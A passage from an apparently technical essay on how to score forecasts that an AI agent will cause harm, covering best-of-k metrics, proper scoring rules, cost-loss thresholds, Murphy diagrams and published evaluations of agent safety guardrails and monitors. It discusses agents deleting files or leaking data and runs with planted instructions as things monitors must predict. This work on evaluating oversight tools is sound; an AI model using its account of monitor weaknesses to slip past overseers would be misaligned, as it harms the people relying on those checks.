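The two results fit together once the bins have K dimensions. The distance to the nearest draw then shrinks in proportion to (NP)^(−1/K), because the draws have more directions in which to miss. Repeating the argument makes the best P proportional to p raised to the power K/(K + r), where r is 1 if the error is a distance and 2 if it is a squared distance. Thiede and Brahma's theorem has K = 1 and r = 1, which gives the square root. Zhou and colleagues use squared distance, so the power is 1/3 in one dimension and 0.998 in 1,200. Raising a bell curve to the power 1/3 triples its variance and widens it by 73%. (Thiede and Brahma also report a simulation in ten dimensions that favoured a power close to 0.5. The formula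 gives 0.91 there and doesn't explain their result.)

The 0.08% figure applies only when N is large enough for some draw to land very near the actual path. With 1,200 coordinates, no realistic number of draws achieves that. Zhou and colleagues found that the best spread still grew by more than 130% as N rose from 10 to 2,000.

A rough calculation gives the best forecast spread when only the closest of N draws is scored. If the truth has spread σ and the forecast has spread s in each of K dimensions, the squared distance from a draw to the truth averages K(σ² + s²), with a standard deviation between draws of about 2sσ√K. If the closest draw is c standard deviations below the average, its squared distance is smallest when s = cσ/√K. For K = 1,200, this is about 4% of the true spread at N = 10 and 10% at N = 2,000. When no draw can get close to the truth, the best strategy is to keep all of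 them near the centre.

Tuning on the closest-run error can make a forecast far too narrow as well as too wide. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the random noise in a driver's acceleration had a true intensity of 0.47. Tuning on the closest of 500 runs gave a median estimate of 0.185. Exact likelihood gave 0.468, but in a setting where the other parameters were known. Zhou and colleagues recommend likelihood where the simulator can supply it and the energy score otherwise.

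### Distinct actions

Agents choose among distinct actions, so a draw either matches what happened or it doesn't. Suppose the evaluator takes N independent draws from the predictor and records a miss if none of them matches. An action with forecast probability q escapes all N draws with probability (1 − q)^N, so the expected miss rate is

Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^N.

To find the best report, consider moving a little probability from one action to another. At the minimum this gains nothing, so pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(N−1) must be the same for every action that gets any probability. Solving for qᵢ gives

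qᵢ = 1 − c pᵢ^(−1/(N−1)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. If the formula gives a negative number for some action, the best report for that action is zero, and c has to be recalculated for the rest.

By the formula, the best odds to report with two actions are the true odds raised to the power 1/(N − 1). For a true 1% risk of harm, the best report is 1% at N = 2, 29% at N = 6 and 44% at N = 20. As N grows, the best report approaches 50% whatever the true risk.

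The four modes of the running example make matters less predictable. Here are the expected miss rates of the four predictors.

| Predictor | N = 2 | N = 6 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9.34% | 6.07% | 2.24% |
| Complacent | 9.18% | 6.08% | 2.34% |
| Alarmist | 35.7% | 9.39% | 3.59% |
| Flat | 56.3% | 17.8% | 0.32% |

With two draws (N = 2), the complacent predictor has the lowest miss rate. With six, the honest predictor's miss rate is slightly lower than the complacent one's. With 20, the flat predictor, which uses no information about the agent, misses about a seventh as often as the honest one. The miss rate at N = 2 has the same formula as the term that brier-minFDE adds.

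At N = 6, the best report gives 61% to finishing, 39% to asking, 0.3% to deletion and nothing to sending data out, so it understates the true 1% risk of harm. At N = 20, it gives 37% to finishing, 29% to asking, 20% to deletion and 14% to sending data out, which puts harm at 33%. The best report also depends on how the evaluator groups the modes. Merging them into harm and no harm raises the reported risk of harm at N = 6 from 0.3% to 29%, although the true risk is still 1%.

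### Lists without probabilities

A predictor may instead choose its k forecasts as a set, with no repeats. Its expected miss rate is then one minus the total probability of the listed actions, so the best list is the k most likely actions. In the running example, the best list of two is finishing and asking. The best list of three adds deletion, and a list of four also includes sending data out, so every predictor gets a perfect score at that length.

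A harmful action makes the list only if it ranks high enough, and its rank depends on how finely the evaluator divides the harmless actions. If the evaluator splits a question with a 9% probability into ten different questions at 0.9% each, deletion at 0.8% falls from third place to twelfth, although the risk has not changed. It makes more sense to merge harmless variants before ranking, or to reserve places for harmful actions. With reserved places, however, the list always includes harmful actions, so the evaluator still needs probabilities to decide which ones deserve attention.

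Counting matches one step at a time inflates a predictor's score further. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem for crowds. If the evaluator picks the best forecast separately for each pedestrian, the picks may form a scene that the predictor never forecast. The same can happen with the steps of an agent's run. Three guesses at each of ten steps allow 59,049 combinations, and a predictor gets full credit if any of them is right, even if it never forecast those steps together as one plan.

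### Coverage as a second metric

Few defenders of best-of-k metrics still propose using them alone. Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting the closest-draw error together with the log-likelihood of the recorded position at each time step. They see the two as complementary because the step-by-step likelihood rewards a sharp forecast but doesn't account for how the steps depend on one another, while the closest-draw error is measured over the whole path.

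Petit and colleagues follow this practice for aircraft, reporting best-of-k errors for 1, 5 and 20 draws and a likelihood estimated by drawing 50 forecasts and smoothing them into a density. In one of their artificial examples, the forecasts form two tight groups, one for each of two equally plausible manoeuvres. In another, they are widely scattered. The closest of 20 draws is about equally near the truth in both, but the scattered forecasts give the actual outcome a much lower likelihood. They note that this likelihood only approximates the log score, because they smooth the forecasts and set a minimum width of 50 metres to keep a collapsed forecast from getting an extreme score.

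The best-of-k error helps detect when a model has dropped a whole manoeuvre, because it stays high however many forecasts the model draws. It is less useful for ranking predictors. If the likelihood favours one predictor and the miss rate at 20 draws favours another with a flatter distribution, averaging the two results brings back some of the miss rate's distortion.

Finet and colleagues suggest plotting the error against k instead of choosing a single k. For distinct actions and independent draws, there is an exact reason why this helps. For any forecast probability q,

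−log q = (1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 + (1 − q)³/3 + …

The terms on the right are the chances of a miss with one draw, two draws, three draws and so on, each divided by the number of draws. Adding up a predictor's miss rates in this way therefore gives its log score. This weighted sum is strictly proper, although the miss rate at any single N above one can reward a false report.

However, the curve has to run to thousands of draws to distinguish between low forecasts of harm, such as 0.01% and 1%. When harm occurs, the gap between those two forecasts shrinks from 4.6 nats to 0.19 nats if the evaluator stops at 20 draws.

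### Scoring the likelihood of many rollouts

The most developed attempt to reward varied forecasts without a best-of-k metric is a traffic simulation benchmark from the self-driving company Waymo. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, in which the other simulated road users have to behave like real ones. An entrant gets about one second of recorded traffic and submits 32 simulated continuations, or rollouts, each covering the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. The benchmark then estimates how likely the real continuation is, given the 32 simulated ones.

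A full scene has far too many coordinates for 32 rollouts to give a usable density, so the benchmark scores a handful of features one at a time. In the 2025 version, which Waymo's *Sim Agents* page describes, there are ten:

- four for motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- three for interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision
- three for the road: leaving the road, distance to its edge and running a red light

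That version adds the red-light feature and measures time to collision only for vehicles. For each feature, the benchmark fits a histogram or a smoothed density to the simulated values and uses it to compute the likelihood of the recorded value. The final score is a weighted mean over the features, and higher is better. Waymo has announced no formal competition for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboards remain open. Researchers still use the metric, for instance in *ECoSim* (2026).

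The score rewards variety. Montali and colleagues compared 32 different rollouts from one model with 32 copies of its most likely rollout, and the varied set scored 11% higher. The score also ranks entries differently from minADE, a best-of-k metric. MTR+++ had a smaller minADE than MVTA (1.68 against 1.87 metres) but a lower score (0.608 against 0.636). The original version gave double weight to collisions and leaving the road, which is harmless in itself because the benchmark checks for collisions in every scene.

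The approximations do more harm. Scoring each feature separately ignores how features combine. The benchmark also ignores when things happen, because it pools a feature's values over all time steps and rollouts before making the histogram, as *SceneDiffuser* (2024) explains. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver would not have to brake at exactly the recorded moment. Because of the pooling, even 32 copies of the true future score 0.722 rather than 1. For an agent, pooling would erase the difference between reading a password file before opening an outside connection and reading it afterwards.

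A set of 32 rollouts also often misses rare events. A 1% event is absent from 72% of such sets, and its estimated likelihood then depends entirely on the smoothing.

The way the benchmark combines scenes causes a subtler problem. Montali and colleagues' formula averages log-likelihoods over the time steps of a scene, then converts the result back to a plain likelihood before averaging over scenes. Plain likelihood is not a proper score. On a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a collision occurs, it equals one minus the absolute error from the first section, so it also rewards a forecast of zero for any event with a probability below one half. Averaging logarithms within a scene weakens this bias toward zero when the time steps vary independently, but not when one outcome holds for the whole scene.

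Several entrants in the 2023 competition deliberately removed collisions from their simulations. One discarded sampled futures that contained collisions, and another searched for sets of futures that avoided them. Montali and colleagues warn that this amounts to "trimming the tail of the distribution", because real traffic includes distracted drivers and crashes. They suspect that their data contain too few collisions, or that the metric is limited in some way. Averaging plain likelihoods may be part of the explanation. An agent predictor that filtered every harmful continuation out of its samples would also be trimming the tail, and its score could go up under this kind of averaging.

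## The view that the warning should be scored by the decision it supports

An overseer reads a forecast to decide whether to stop the agent, and a good result on a coverage metric doesn't show that the forecast helps with that decision. Some statisticians therefore score a predictor by the losses that would result from acting on its forecasts.

### Costs and thresholds

Meteorologists call the simplest version the cost-loss model. Suppose a needless interruption costs 1, an unprevented harm costs 100, and an interruption that prevents harm costs nothing. If the probability of harm is q, stepping in has an expected cost of 1 − q, and letting the agent carry on has an expected cost of 100q. Stepping in is cheaper when q exceeds 1/101, which is just under 1%. (If an interruption costs 1 even when it prevents harm, the threshold is exactly 1%.)

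The evaluator scores a predictor by assuming that an overseer follows this rule, then adding up the resulting costs. Here are the average costs per run in the running example, for three costs of harm.

| Predictor | Forecast of harm | Harm costs 10 (threshold 9.1%) | Harm costs 100 (threshold 0.99%) | Harm costs 1,000 (threshold 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Complacent | 0.01% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
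| Alarmist | 50.3% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Flat | 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

No predictor beats the honest one in any column, though every column has ties, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. When harm is 100 times as bad as an interruption, the overseer's choice hardly matters, because the true risk is almost exactly at the threshold. The complacent forecast does damage only if harm is between about 100 and 10,000 times as bad as an interruption. Below that range, an overseer is right to ignore a 1% risk, and above it, even a forecast of 0.01% makes the overseer step in.

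The model also shows how much an overseer gains when a predictor can tell risky runs from safe ones. In the mixed batch, with harm at 100, a constant forecast of 1% leads the overseer to interrupt every run, for a total loss of 990 per 1,000 runs. The discerning predictor gives a risk of 50% only to the 20 runs with planted instructions, which leads to 10 needless interruptions and no harm, for a total loss of 10.

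### Every proper score is an average over thresholds

It helps to scale the two costs so that they add up to one. A false alarm then costs t, a missed harm costs 1 − t, and the overseer's threshold is t. Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, apart from technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these losses over all thresholds. If threshold t has weight w(t), the penalty for a forecast q is

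- after harm: the integral of (1 − t) w(t) from q to 1
- after no harm: the integral of t w(t) from 0 to q.

The limits follow from which overseers would interrupt the agent. Overseers with thresholds above q let it continue and incur a loss if it causes harm, while those with thresholds below q interrupt it and incur a loss if it would have done no harm.

With w(t) = 2 everywhere, the integrals are (1 − q)² and q², which give the Brier score. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), they are −log q and −log(1 − q), which give the log score. The philosopher Levinstein interprets the theorem as being about someone who doesn't yet know what decision a forecast will support. That person's expected loss, averaged over the possible decisions, is a proper score.

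Choosing a score therefore means choosing how much weight to give overseers with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so only 1% of its weight falls on thresholds below 1%, where overseers consider a harm more than 99 times as bad as an interruption. The log score gives thresholds from 0.01% to 1% about as much total weight as those from 1% to 50%, whereas the Brier score gives the higher range about 50 times as much as the lower one.

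The alarmist still scores far worse than the complacent predictor under the log score because it can lose far more at a single threshold. A forecast q incurs a loss at threshold t only if t lies between q and the true probability p, and the expected loss is then the distance from t to p. That distance is at most 0.01 for the complacent predictor but can reach 0.49 for the alarmist. These losses assume that the two costs add up to one, which keeps the cost of harm near 1 at every low threshold. If an evaluator instead fixes the cost of an interruption at 1 and lets the cost of harm vary, the loss at each threshold must be divided by t, which gives low thresholds more weight.

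### A score for a stated range of costs

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, use the theorem in reverse. They start from the threshold that matters, choose a weight concentrated around it, and work out the score, a procedure they call tailoring. Their main family has the weights

w(t) = t^(α−1) (1 − t)^(β−1),

centred on α/(α + β). The Brier score has α = β = 1, and the log score has α = β = 0.

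For an overseer with a threshold near 1%, α = 1 and β = 99 is a natural choice. After rescaling, the penalty is 99(1 − q)^100 if harm happens and 1 − (1 − q)^99 (1 + 99q) if it doesn't. The penalty is therefore 99 for a forecast of zero when harm happens, and 1 for a forecast of certain harm when none does. In the running example, the expected penalty is 0.624 for the honest predictor, 0.980 for the complacent predictor, and 0.990 for both the alarmist and the flat predictor. The score thus penalizes a hundredfold understatement and a fiftyfold overstatement about equally, and it needs no weights on outcomes.

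This score also barely separates a forecast of 20% from one of 50%. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, call a score like this "practically non-strict". That doesn't matter to an overseer who would step in at either forecast, but it would matter to a second user with a threshold of 30%.

An evaluator who can give only a range for how much worse harm is than an interruption can keep the log score's weights on the thresholds in that range and put zero weight on the rest. If harm is between 20 and 2,000 times as bad as an interruption, the thresholds run from 0.05% to 4.8%. Integrating over them amounts to raising any lower forecast to 0.05%, reducing any higher one to 4.8%, and applying the log score for harm against no harm. The complacent predictor then scores 0.021 nats worse than the honest one, and the alarmist scores 0.023 nats worse. No penalty is infinite.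 Unlike the floors that change only the probability of harm, this score is also proper, because the probability of no harm changes to match.

Developers can also train predictors on tailored scores. Buja and colleagues expect the largest gains for simple models that can't fit the true probabilities everywhere, and smaller gains for flexible models. Wessel and colleagues' findings for wind forecasts agree with this.

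How much the choice of score affects a ranking depends on the forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events, and the rank correlation between Brier and log scores was only 0.15. One forecaster, who had made some extreme forecasts that were wrong, came third under the Brier score and last under the log score. With so few people and questions, chance must explain part of this, and Bickel's 1,030 students kept nearly the same order under both scores. But a predictor of rare harm makes extreme forecasts all the time, so its rank could also depend heavily on which score is used.

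### Comparing predictors at every threshold

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) suggests postponing the choice of weights. It plots each predictor's average loss against the threshold in a *Murphy diagram*. A predictor whose curve is lower everywhere does better under every proper score, and every overseer in the cost-loss model should prefer it.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) applies the diagram to four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The curve for the US weather agency NOAA lies below that of the Korean Space Weather Agency, so NOAA's forecasts are better for every use. The Korean curve crosses Trinity College Dublin's. Dublin's forecasts are better for thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean ones are better above 50%. The Korean forecasts have the better Brier score, 0.184 to Dublin's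 0.193. Dublin's have the better log score, because the Korean agency once gave zero probability to what happened, which incurs an infinite penalty. Someone who would act on a 1% risk would be better served by Dublin's forecasts, but would choose the Korean ones if they went by the Brier score.

When harm is rare, the usual horizontal axis from 0 to 1 hides most of the important differences between predictors. The honest and complacent predictors' curves differ only at thresholds between 0.01% and 1%, which take up a hundredth of the axis. At a threshold of 0.1%, the complacent predictor's loss is ten times the honest one's. A logarithmic axis would make this gap visible.

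When curves cross, the diagram shows no overall winner. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which extends the method to forecasts of financial losses, acknowledges that this may be awkward for someone who must choose a forecaster. Still, a crossing at 40% doesn't matter to an overseer whose threshold is certainly below 5%.

### Finley's tornadoes

Many monitors either issue a warning or stay silent. An early lesson about scoring them comes from J. P. Finley, who published the results of experimental tornado forecasts in the United States in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Finley reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct, and how critics replied within months. NOAA's *Our Stories* reports that he made 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes. He would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado.

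Tornadoes followed 28 of Finley's 100 warnings, and another 23 tornadoes came without a warning. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed tornado as a loss of k, the total loss is 72 + 23k for Finley's forecasts, 51k for never warning, and 2,752 for always warning. Finley's forecasts therefore have the lowest loss of the three for any k between about 2.6 and 117. Scoring by accuracy amounts to setting k at 1, and few people who live near tornadoes would accept that a missed tornado is no worse than a false alarm.

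Other measures also weigh misses against false alarms, but less obviously. The Hanssen–Kuipers score is the share of tornadoes with a warning (55%) minus the share of quiet cases with one (2.6%), which gives 52%. A forecaster does best on it by warning whenever the probability exceeds the overall rate of tornadoes, as if a miss were 54 times as bad as a false alarm. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from an Australian weather research centre, also reports a Heidke score of 36%, the improvement in accuracy over chance, and an odds ratio of about 45. This ratio means that the odds of a warning were about 45 times as high when a tornado followed as when none did. The page instead explains it as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm, but 72 of the 100 warnings were false alarms.

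Most such measures shrink toward zero as the event gets rarer, even for a forecaster with real skill, because the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F both shrink. Christopher Ferro and David Stephenson proposed the extremal dependence indices in 2011 to deal with this. The basic one is

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H).

The extremal dependence index (EDI) is 1 for perfect warnings and 0 for warnings issued at random. Suppose one monitor has a hit rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and another, for a rarer harm, has rates of 10% and 0.01%. The Hanssen–Kuipers score is 0.31 for the first monitor and 0.10 for the second. The EDI is 0.6 for both, because in each case the hit rate is the fourth root of the false-alarm rate. Finley's tornado forecasts have an EDI of 0.72.

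The EDI can be far too high for a monitor that almost always warns. A hit rate of 99.9% and a false-alarm rate of 99% give an EDI of 0.82. A symmetric version, which also uses the logarithms of 1 − H and 1 − F, gives 0.20. Both indices are useful for checking whether a monitor's skill holds up as harm gets rarer, but not for deciding whether to act on its warnings, because neither accounts for how bad misses and false alarms are.

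### What recall and AUC leave out

Recall is the share of harmful cases that get a warning, so a monitor that always warns has a recall of 100%. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the warning threshold varies. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random harmful run gets a higher forecast than a random harmless one, counting ties as half. Like other ranking measures, AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, not their size.

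In the mixed batch, the discerning predictor has an AUC of 0.995, and dividing all its forecasts by 100 would not change that. But an overseer with a threshold of 1% would then never step in, and would incur a loss of 1,000 per 1,000 runs. An overseer who relied on the constant forecast, which has an AUC of 0.5, would incur a smaller loss of 990.

Anyone with enough recorded harms could correct such forecasts, so a high AUC does show that a predictor can be useful. But Dimitriadis and colleagues, following the statistician David Hand, describe a further flaw in AUC as an overall score. For calibrated forecasts, AUC is also an average of losses over thresholds, but the weights depend on the predictor's own forecasts. Comparing two predictors by AUC can therefore mean weighing missed harms against false alarms differently for each.

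### How researchers have scored guardrails for agents

Guardrails that look ahead have mostly received yes-or-no scores. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven prediction models on recorded runs from two environments, office-style digital work and household tasks. Because the runs were recorded, a guardrail couldn't prevent the outcome it predicted. Given the history and a proposed action, each model judged whether a particular step would be risky. That step was either the proposed action or a later one, up to five steps ahead in the digital tasks and two in the household tasks.

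The results repeat Finley's problem. Because most steps were harmless, models often had high accuracy but weak recall of risky steps. For several models, recall fell markedly beyond the proposed action, though not steadily for every model, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Choosing a method by its accuracy can lead to the wrong choice. With Qwen3.5-27B, on the most distant step and with the task's rules in view, imagining the run step by step gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging that step directly.

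Zhao and colleagues also used the predictions to block a live agent's actions. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised safety from 76.8 to 85.1 on a 100-point scale and left task completion nearly unchanged, going from 83.6 to 82.4. They then reversed every prediction, so that the guardrail blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Safety rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An evaluator who looked only at safety would have ranked the reversed guardrail first. Penalizing interruptions in the score prevents this mistake.

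In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) come closer to weighing a monitor's errors by their consequences. Their monitor sorts an agent's situation into five risk levels, estimates from past runs how often each level leads to another, and computes the probability of a violation within the next few steps. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. They call the warning threshold a policy decision and suggest a lower one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant.

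Harm was common in those 72 runs, 38 of which contained violations. If the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same when only one run in 100 was harmful, 10,000 runs would produce about 95 true alarms and 1,165 false ones. Counting each missed harm as a loss of 100 and each false alarm as a loss of 1, the monitor's total loss would still be only about 1,690, compared with 10,000 for never intervening and 9,900 for always intervening. However, the false-alarm rate is based on only 34 safe runs, and its 95% interval is 5% to 27%. Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested no threshold below 5% and did not check whether the computed probabilities match the frequency of violations. An overseer who wants to act on a 1% risk therefore can't tell from these results whether the monitor's 1% estimates are accurate.

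*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets its thresholds so that only a chosen share of safe runs triggers an alarm, without weighing how bad false alarms and missed warnings are. Limiting false alarms this way makes sense when people have time to review only so many alarms, but the thresholds may not keep the rate at the chosen level on other data. With thresholds fixed on SafetyDrift data, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% on held-out runs from the same source and 29.4% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use under attack.

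Lin and colleagues report recall, false alarms, timing and F1, which combines recall with the share of warnings that are right. On a third benchmark, ASSE-Security, the full system had a recall of 77.2% and a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. A version without the part that carries information from step to step had a recall of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 73.7%. The full system had the higher F1, 82.9 to 74.7. But if one run in 100 were harmful, an overseer should prefer the full system only if one harm is less bad than about 280 interruptions. If a harm is worse than that, the other version is the better choice, even though it raises seven times as many false alarms.

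### Scoring the plan in driving

A self-driving car's planner turns forecasts into steering and braking, and some researchers score forecasts by their effect on the plan. Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed in 2020 running a planner once with the true positions of nearby objects and once with the detected ones, then measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of plans. Boris Ivanovic and Marco Pavone later weighted forecast errors by how strongly the planner's cost function responds to them. An error about a cyclist in front of the car therefore counts for much more than the same error about a car parked three streets away.

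The counterpart for an agent is to score the oversight system's response, including milder steps than stopping the run, such as asking the user or removing a permission. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is safe if the decision maker always takes the action that is best according to the forecast, because the resulting loss is then a proper score.

The guarantee fails when the response rule is poorly set. Suppose harm carries a loss of 100, the true risk is 2%, and the overseer steps in only above 5%. The honest forecast leads to an expected loss of 2, while a false forecast of 6% leads to 0.98. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes up for the overseer's threshold being too high. An evaluator who scores predictors through an existing guardrail may therefore select whichever one happens to offset that guardrail's faults.

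### When nobody agrees on the costs

People may not know how much harm a leak would do, and the people it harms are often not the ones burdened by interruptions. People may even disagree about how much harm a warning does. NOAA recounts that General William Hazen ended tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed the predictions would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster with a good score on a standard measure can still serve a user badly if it never considered how much each kind of error matters to that user. In their example, half of all events happen, and a forecaster says 0% or 100% every time and is right in 80% of cases. Its average Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But suppose a user counts a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9. Over 100 events, following the forecaster leads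 to 10 misses and 10 false alarms, a total loss of 100. Acting every time, as a constant 50% forecast would suggest, leads to 50 false alarms, a loss of 50. They prove that every bounded proper score has this problem.

Calibration limits how much a user can lose by relying on the forecasts. If forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by e on average, a user whose gains and losses lie between −1 and 1 does at most 4e worse per case than someone who acts on the overall rate. This limit gives little protection when harm is rare. If an unprevented harm is a loss of 1 and happens in 1% of runs, missing every harm means an average loss of 0.01 per run, and an average forecast error of 0.0025 already allows a loss that large.

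The objection seems to me to apply equally to every other score, because all proper scores weight thresholds, whether or not anyone chose the weights.

Someone who reports a Brier score without discussing how harmful each kind of error is still gives 99% of the weight to overseers with thresholds above 1%. People who can't agree on exactly how many needless interruptions are as bad as one leak can often agree that the number is between 20 and a million. That range is enough to limit a Murphy diagram to the thresholds in dispute, or to build a score from them.

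### One probability for several kinds of harm

A single probability of harm doesn't show which type of harm is likely. Dhodapkar and Pishori list this among the limits of their monitor, which can't distinguish a data leak from a misuse of privileges. The type matters because different harms need different remedies. Suppose making a backup causes a loss of 0.1 and prevents a deletion that would cause a loss of 20, while cutting off network access causes a loss of 1 and prevents a leak that would cause a loss of 1,000. If each remedy causes the same loss whether or not it turns out to be needed, the overseer should make the backup when the probability of deletion exceeds 0.5% and cut off network access when the probability of a leak exceeds 0.1%.

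In the running example, the honest predictor forecasts risks of 0.8% and 0.2%, so the overseer takes both precautions, for a loss of 1.10 per run. A predictor that swapped the two figures would give the same total risk of 1%, but the overseer would skip the backup, and the average loss would rise to 1.16. With the complacent predictor, the overseer takes neither precaution, and the loss is 2.16.

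Adding up separate losses this way works when each remedy deals with one harm. If the only remedy is to stop the run, the overseer should compare the loss from stopping with the expected damage, which is the sum of each harm's probability times the loss it would cause. The theory is less helpful for decisions that depend on the whole list of actions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more outcomes, no family of simple scores with a finite number of parameters can generate all proper scores as the thresholds do for a yes-or-no event. They also show that a predictor can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still serve some users badly. A Murphy diagram for each kind of harm can therefore miss errors that matter to an overseer whose choice depends on several harms at once.

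## Does extra weight on harmful actions help to rank predictors?

The ordinary log score and the better of the weighted scores are proper, so with unlimited data none would rank a wrong forecast above the correct one. But real tests have a limited number of runs, and in most of them the agent does nothing harmful. Supporters of weighting hope that a score focused on harm will show with fewer runs which predictor forecasts harm better. Lerch and colleagues tested this in simulations and mostly found no such benefit.

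### Five observations in the tail

In their first experiment, Lerch and colleagues drew observations from a standard normal distribution and scored two forecasts. One forecast was that same distribution. The other was a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and variance, under which extreme values are more likely. They used a Diebold–Mariano test to check whether either forecast scored significantly better. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often the normal forecast scored significantly better.

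The weighted scores concentrated on values below a threshold. The sample grew as the threshold became more extreme, so that an average of five observations fell below it. That takes 100 observations if 5% of the probability lies below the threshold, and 500 if 1% does. The larger samples may be why the weighted tests seemed to gain power as the threshold moved into the tail. On the same samples, the unweighted log score was competitive with the weighted scores, and in a one-sided version of the test it had much more power than they did at extreme thresholds.

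Lerch and colleagues explain this with a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose that one of two fully specified distributions, f₀ and f₁, produced the data. We want a test that rejects f₀ as often as possible when f₁ is true, but rejects a true f₀ at most 5% of the time. The best test divides the likelihood of the data under f₁ by their likelihood under f₀, and rejects f₀ if the ratio exceeds a cutoff. For independent observations, the logarithm of this ratio is

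Σ log f₁(yₜ) − Σ log f₀(yₜ),

which is the difference between the two forecasts' total log scores. No test based on a weighted score can have more power at the same error rate. The Diebold–Mariano test on the log score falls a little short of this limit, because it has to estimate its cutoff from the data.

A weighted score does worse here because it discards evidence from outside the tail. The scaled t distribution also differs from the normal one in the middle, where its peak is about 23% higher. So in a sample of 500 with five observations in the tail, the other 495 also help to show which forecast is right.

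### When neither forecast is true

The Neyman–Pearson argument assumes that one of the forecasts is exactly right, which real predictors never are. Lerch and colleagues therefore ran a second pair of experiments, with 100 observations each, in which both forecasts were wrong. They used three distributions that were identical below zero: a normal distribution, one with a heavier right tail, and an even mixture of the two.

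The mixture was the better forecast in both comparisons. When the data came from the normal distribution, the comparison was with the heavy-tailed forecast, and two of the three weighted scores picked the mixture more often as the threshold rose. When the data came from the heavy-tailed distribution, the comparison was with the normal forecast. The weighted scores then picked the mixture less often as the threshold rose, and two of them picked the normal forecast more often.

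This happens because often none of the 100 observations lies above a high threshold. The score then depends only on how much probability each forecast gave to the region above the threshold, and the forecast that gave less wins. Lerch and colleagues suspect that this also explains some of the success in the first case, where the better forecast happened to have the lighter tail.

This is a bad bias for an overseer, because a test with no harmful runs favours the predictor that gives harm the lowest probability. Lerch and colleagues note that unweighted scores don't have this problem in their setting, where moderate values still help to show which forecast has the right shape. I doubt that this carries over to agents, because how often an agent finishes a task or asks a question need not reveal anything about how often it deletes files. In a test with no harmful runs, a predictor that understates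 the chance of harm beats an accurate one under the ordinary log score too.

Lerch and colleagues also compared forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Putting the weight on low growth or high inflation gave rankings similar to those of the unweighted score, but the p-values were generally larger, so differences between the forecasts were harder to establish.

### When only the harmful region matters

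Holzmann and Klar reply that these experiments leave out the case where weighting is useful. In the second pair, the right tail was the region of interest and every forecast was correct on the left, so a weighted score had no errors there to ignore. They instead consider a forecast that is good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere.

In one of their simulations, the data are again normally distributed. The first forecast is correct above zero but has too heavy a left tail, and the second is its mirror image. The two forecasts have equally large overall errors, so tests on unweighted scores favour the first in only about 2.5% of trials, as expected by chance. If only values above zero matter, the first forecast is clearly better, and tests on weighted scores favour it more often. The conditional likelihood loses this advantage at high thresholds because too few observations remain.

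Holzmann and Klar also ask a different question, namely which forecast gives the right probabilities inside the region, and leave open how the remaining probability is divided. For this question, they prove that the censored likelihood gives a more powerful test than any other weighted score that ignores what happens outside the region. Once the evaluator merges all harmless actions into one, each forecast is again a complete distribution, now over a shorter list, so the Neyman–Pearson argument applies there.

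De Punder and colleagues extend the proof to series of forecasts in which the region can change over time. They also show that the conditional likelihood does not give the most powerful test. But they acknowledge that there is generally no single best test when both forecasts are wrong. The theorem therefore supports censoring most firmly when one of the forecasts is correct, a situation that evaluators of real predictors don't face.

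Holzmann and Klar's data on Deutsche Bank shares show that the ranking of two forecasts can depend on which region is weighted. They compared two forecasts of daily returns over 1,525 days, one with a symmetric distribution of surprises and one with a skewed distribution. The forecasts' log scores did not differ significantly (test statistic −0.39). For losses of at least 1%, the censored likelihood favoured the skewed forecast (2.38), and for gains it favoured the symmetric one (−1.93). They call the symmetric forecast clearly superior for gains, but the statistic falls just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96 in absolute value.

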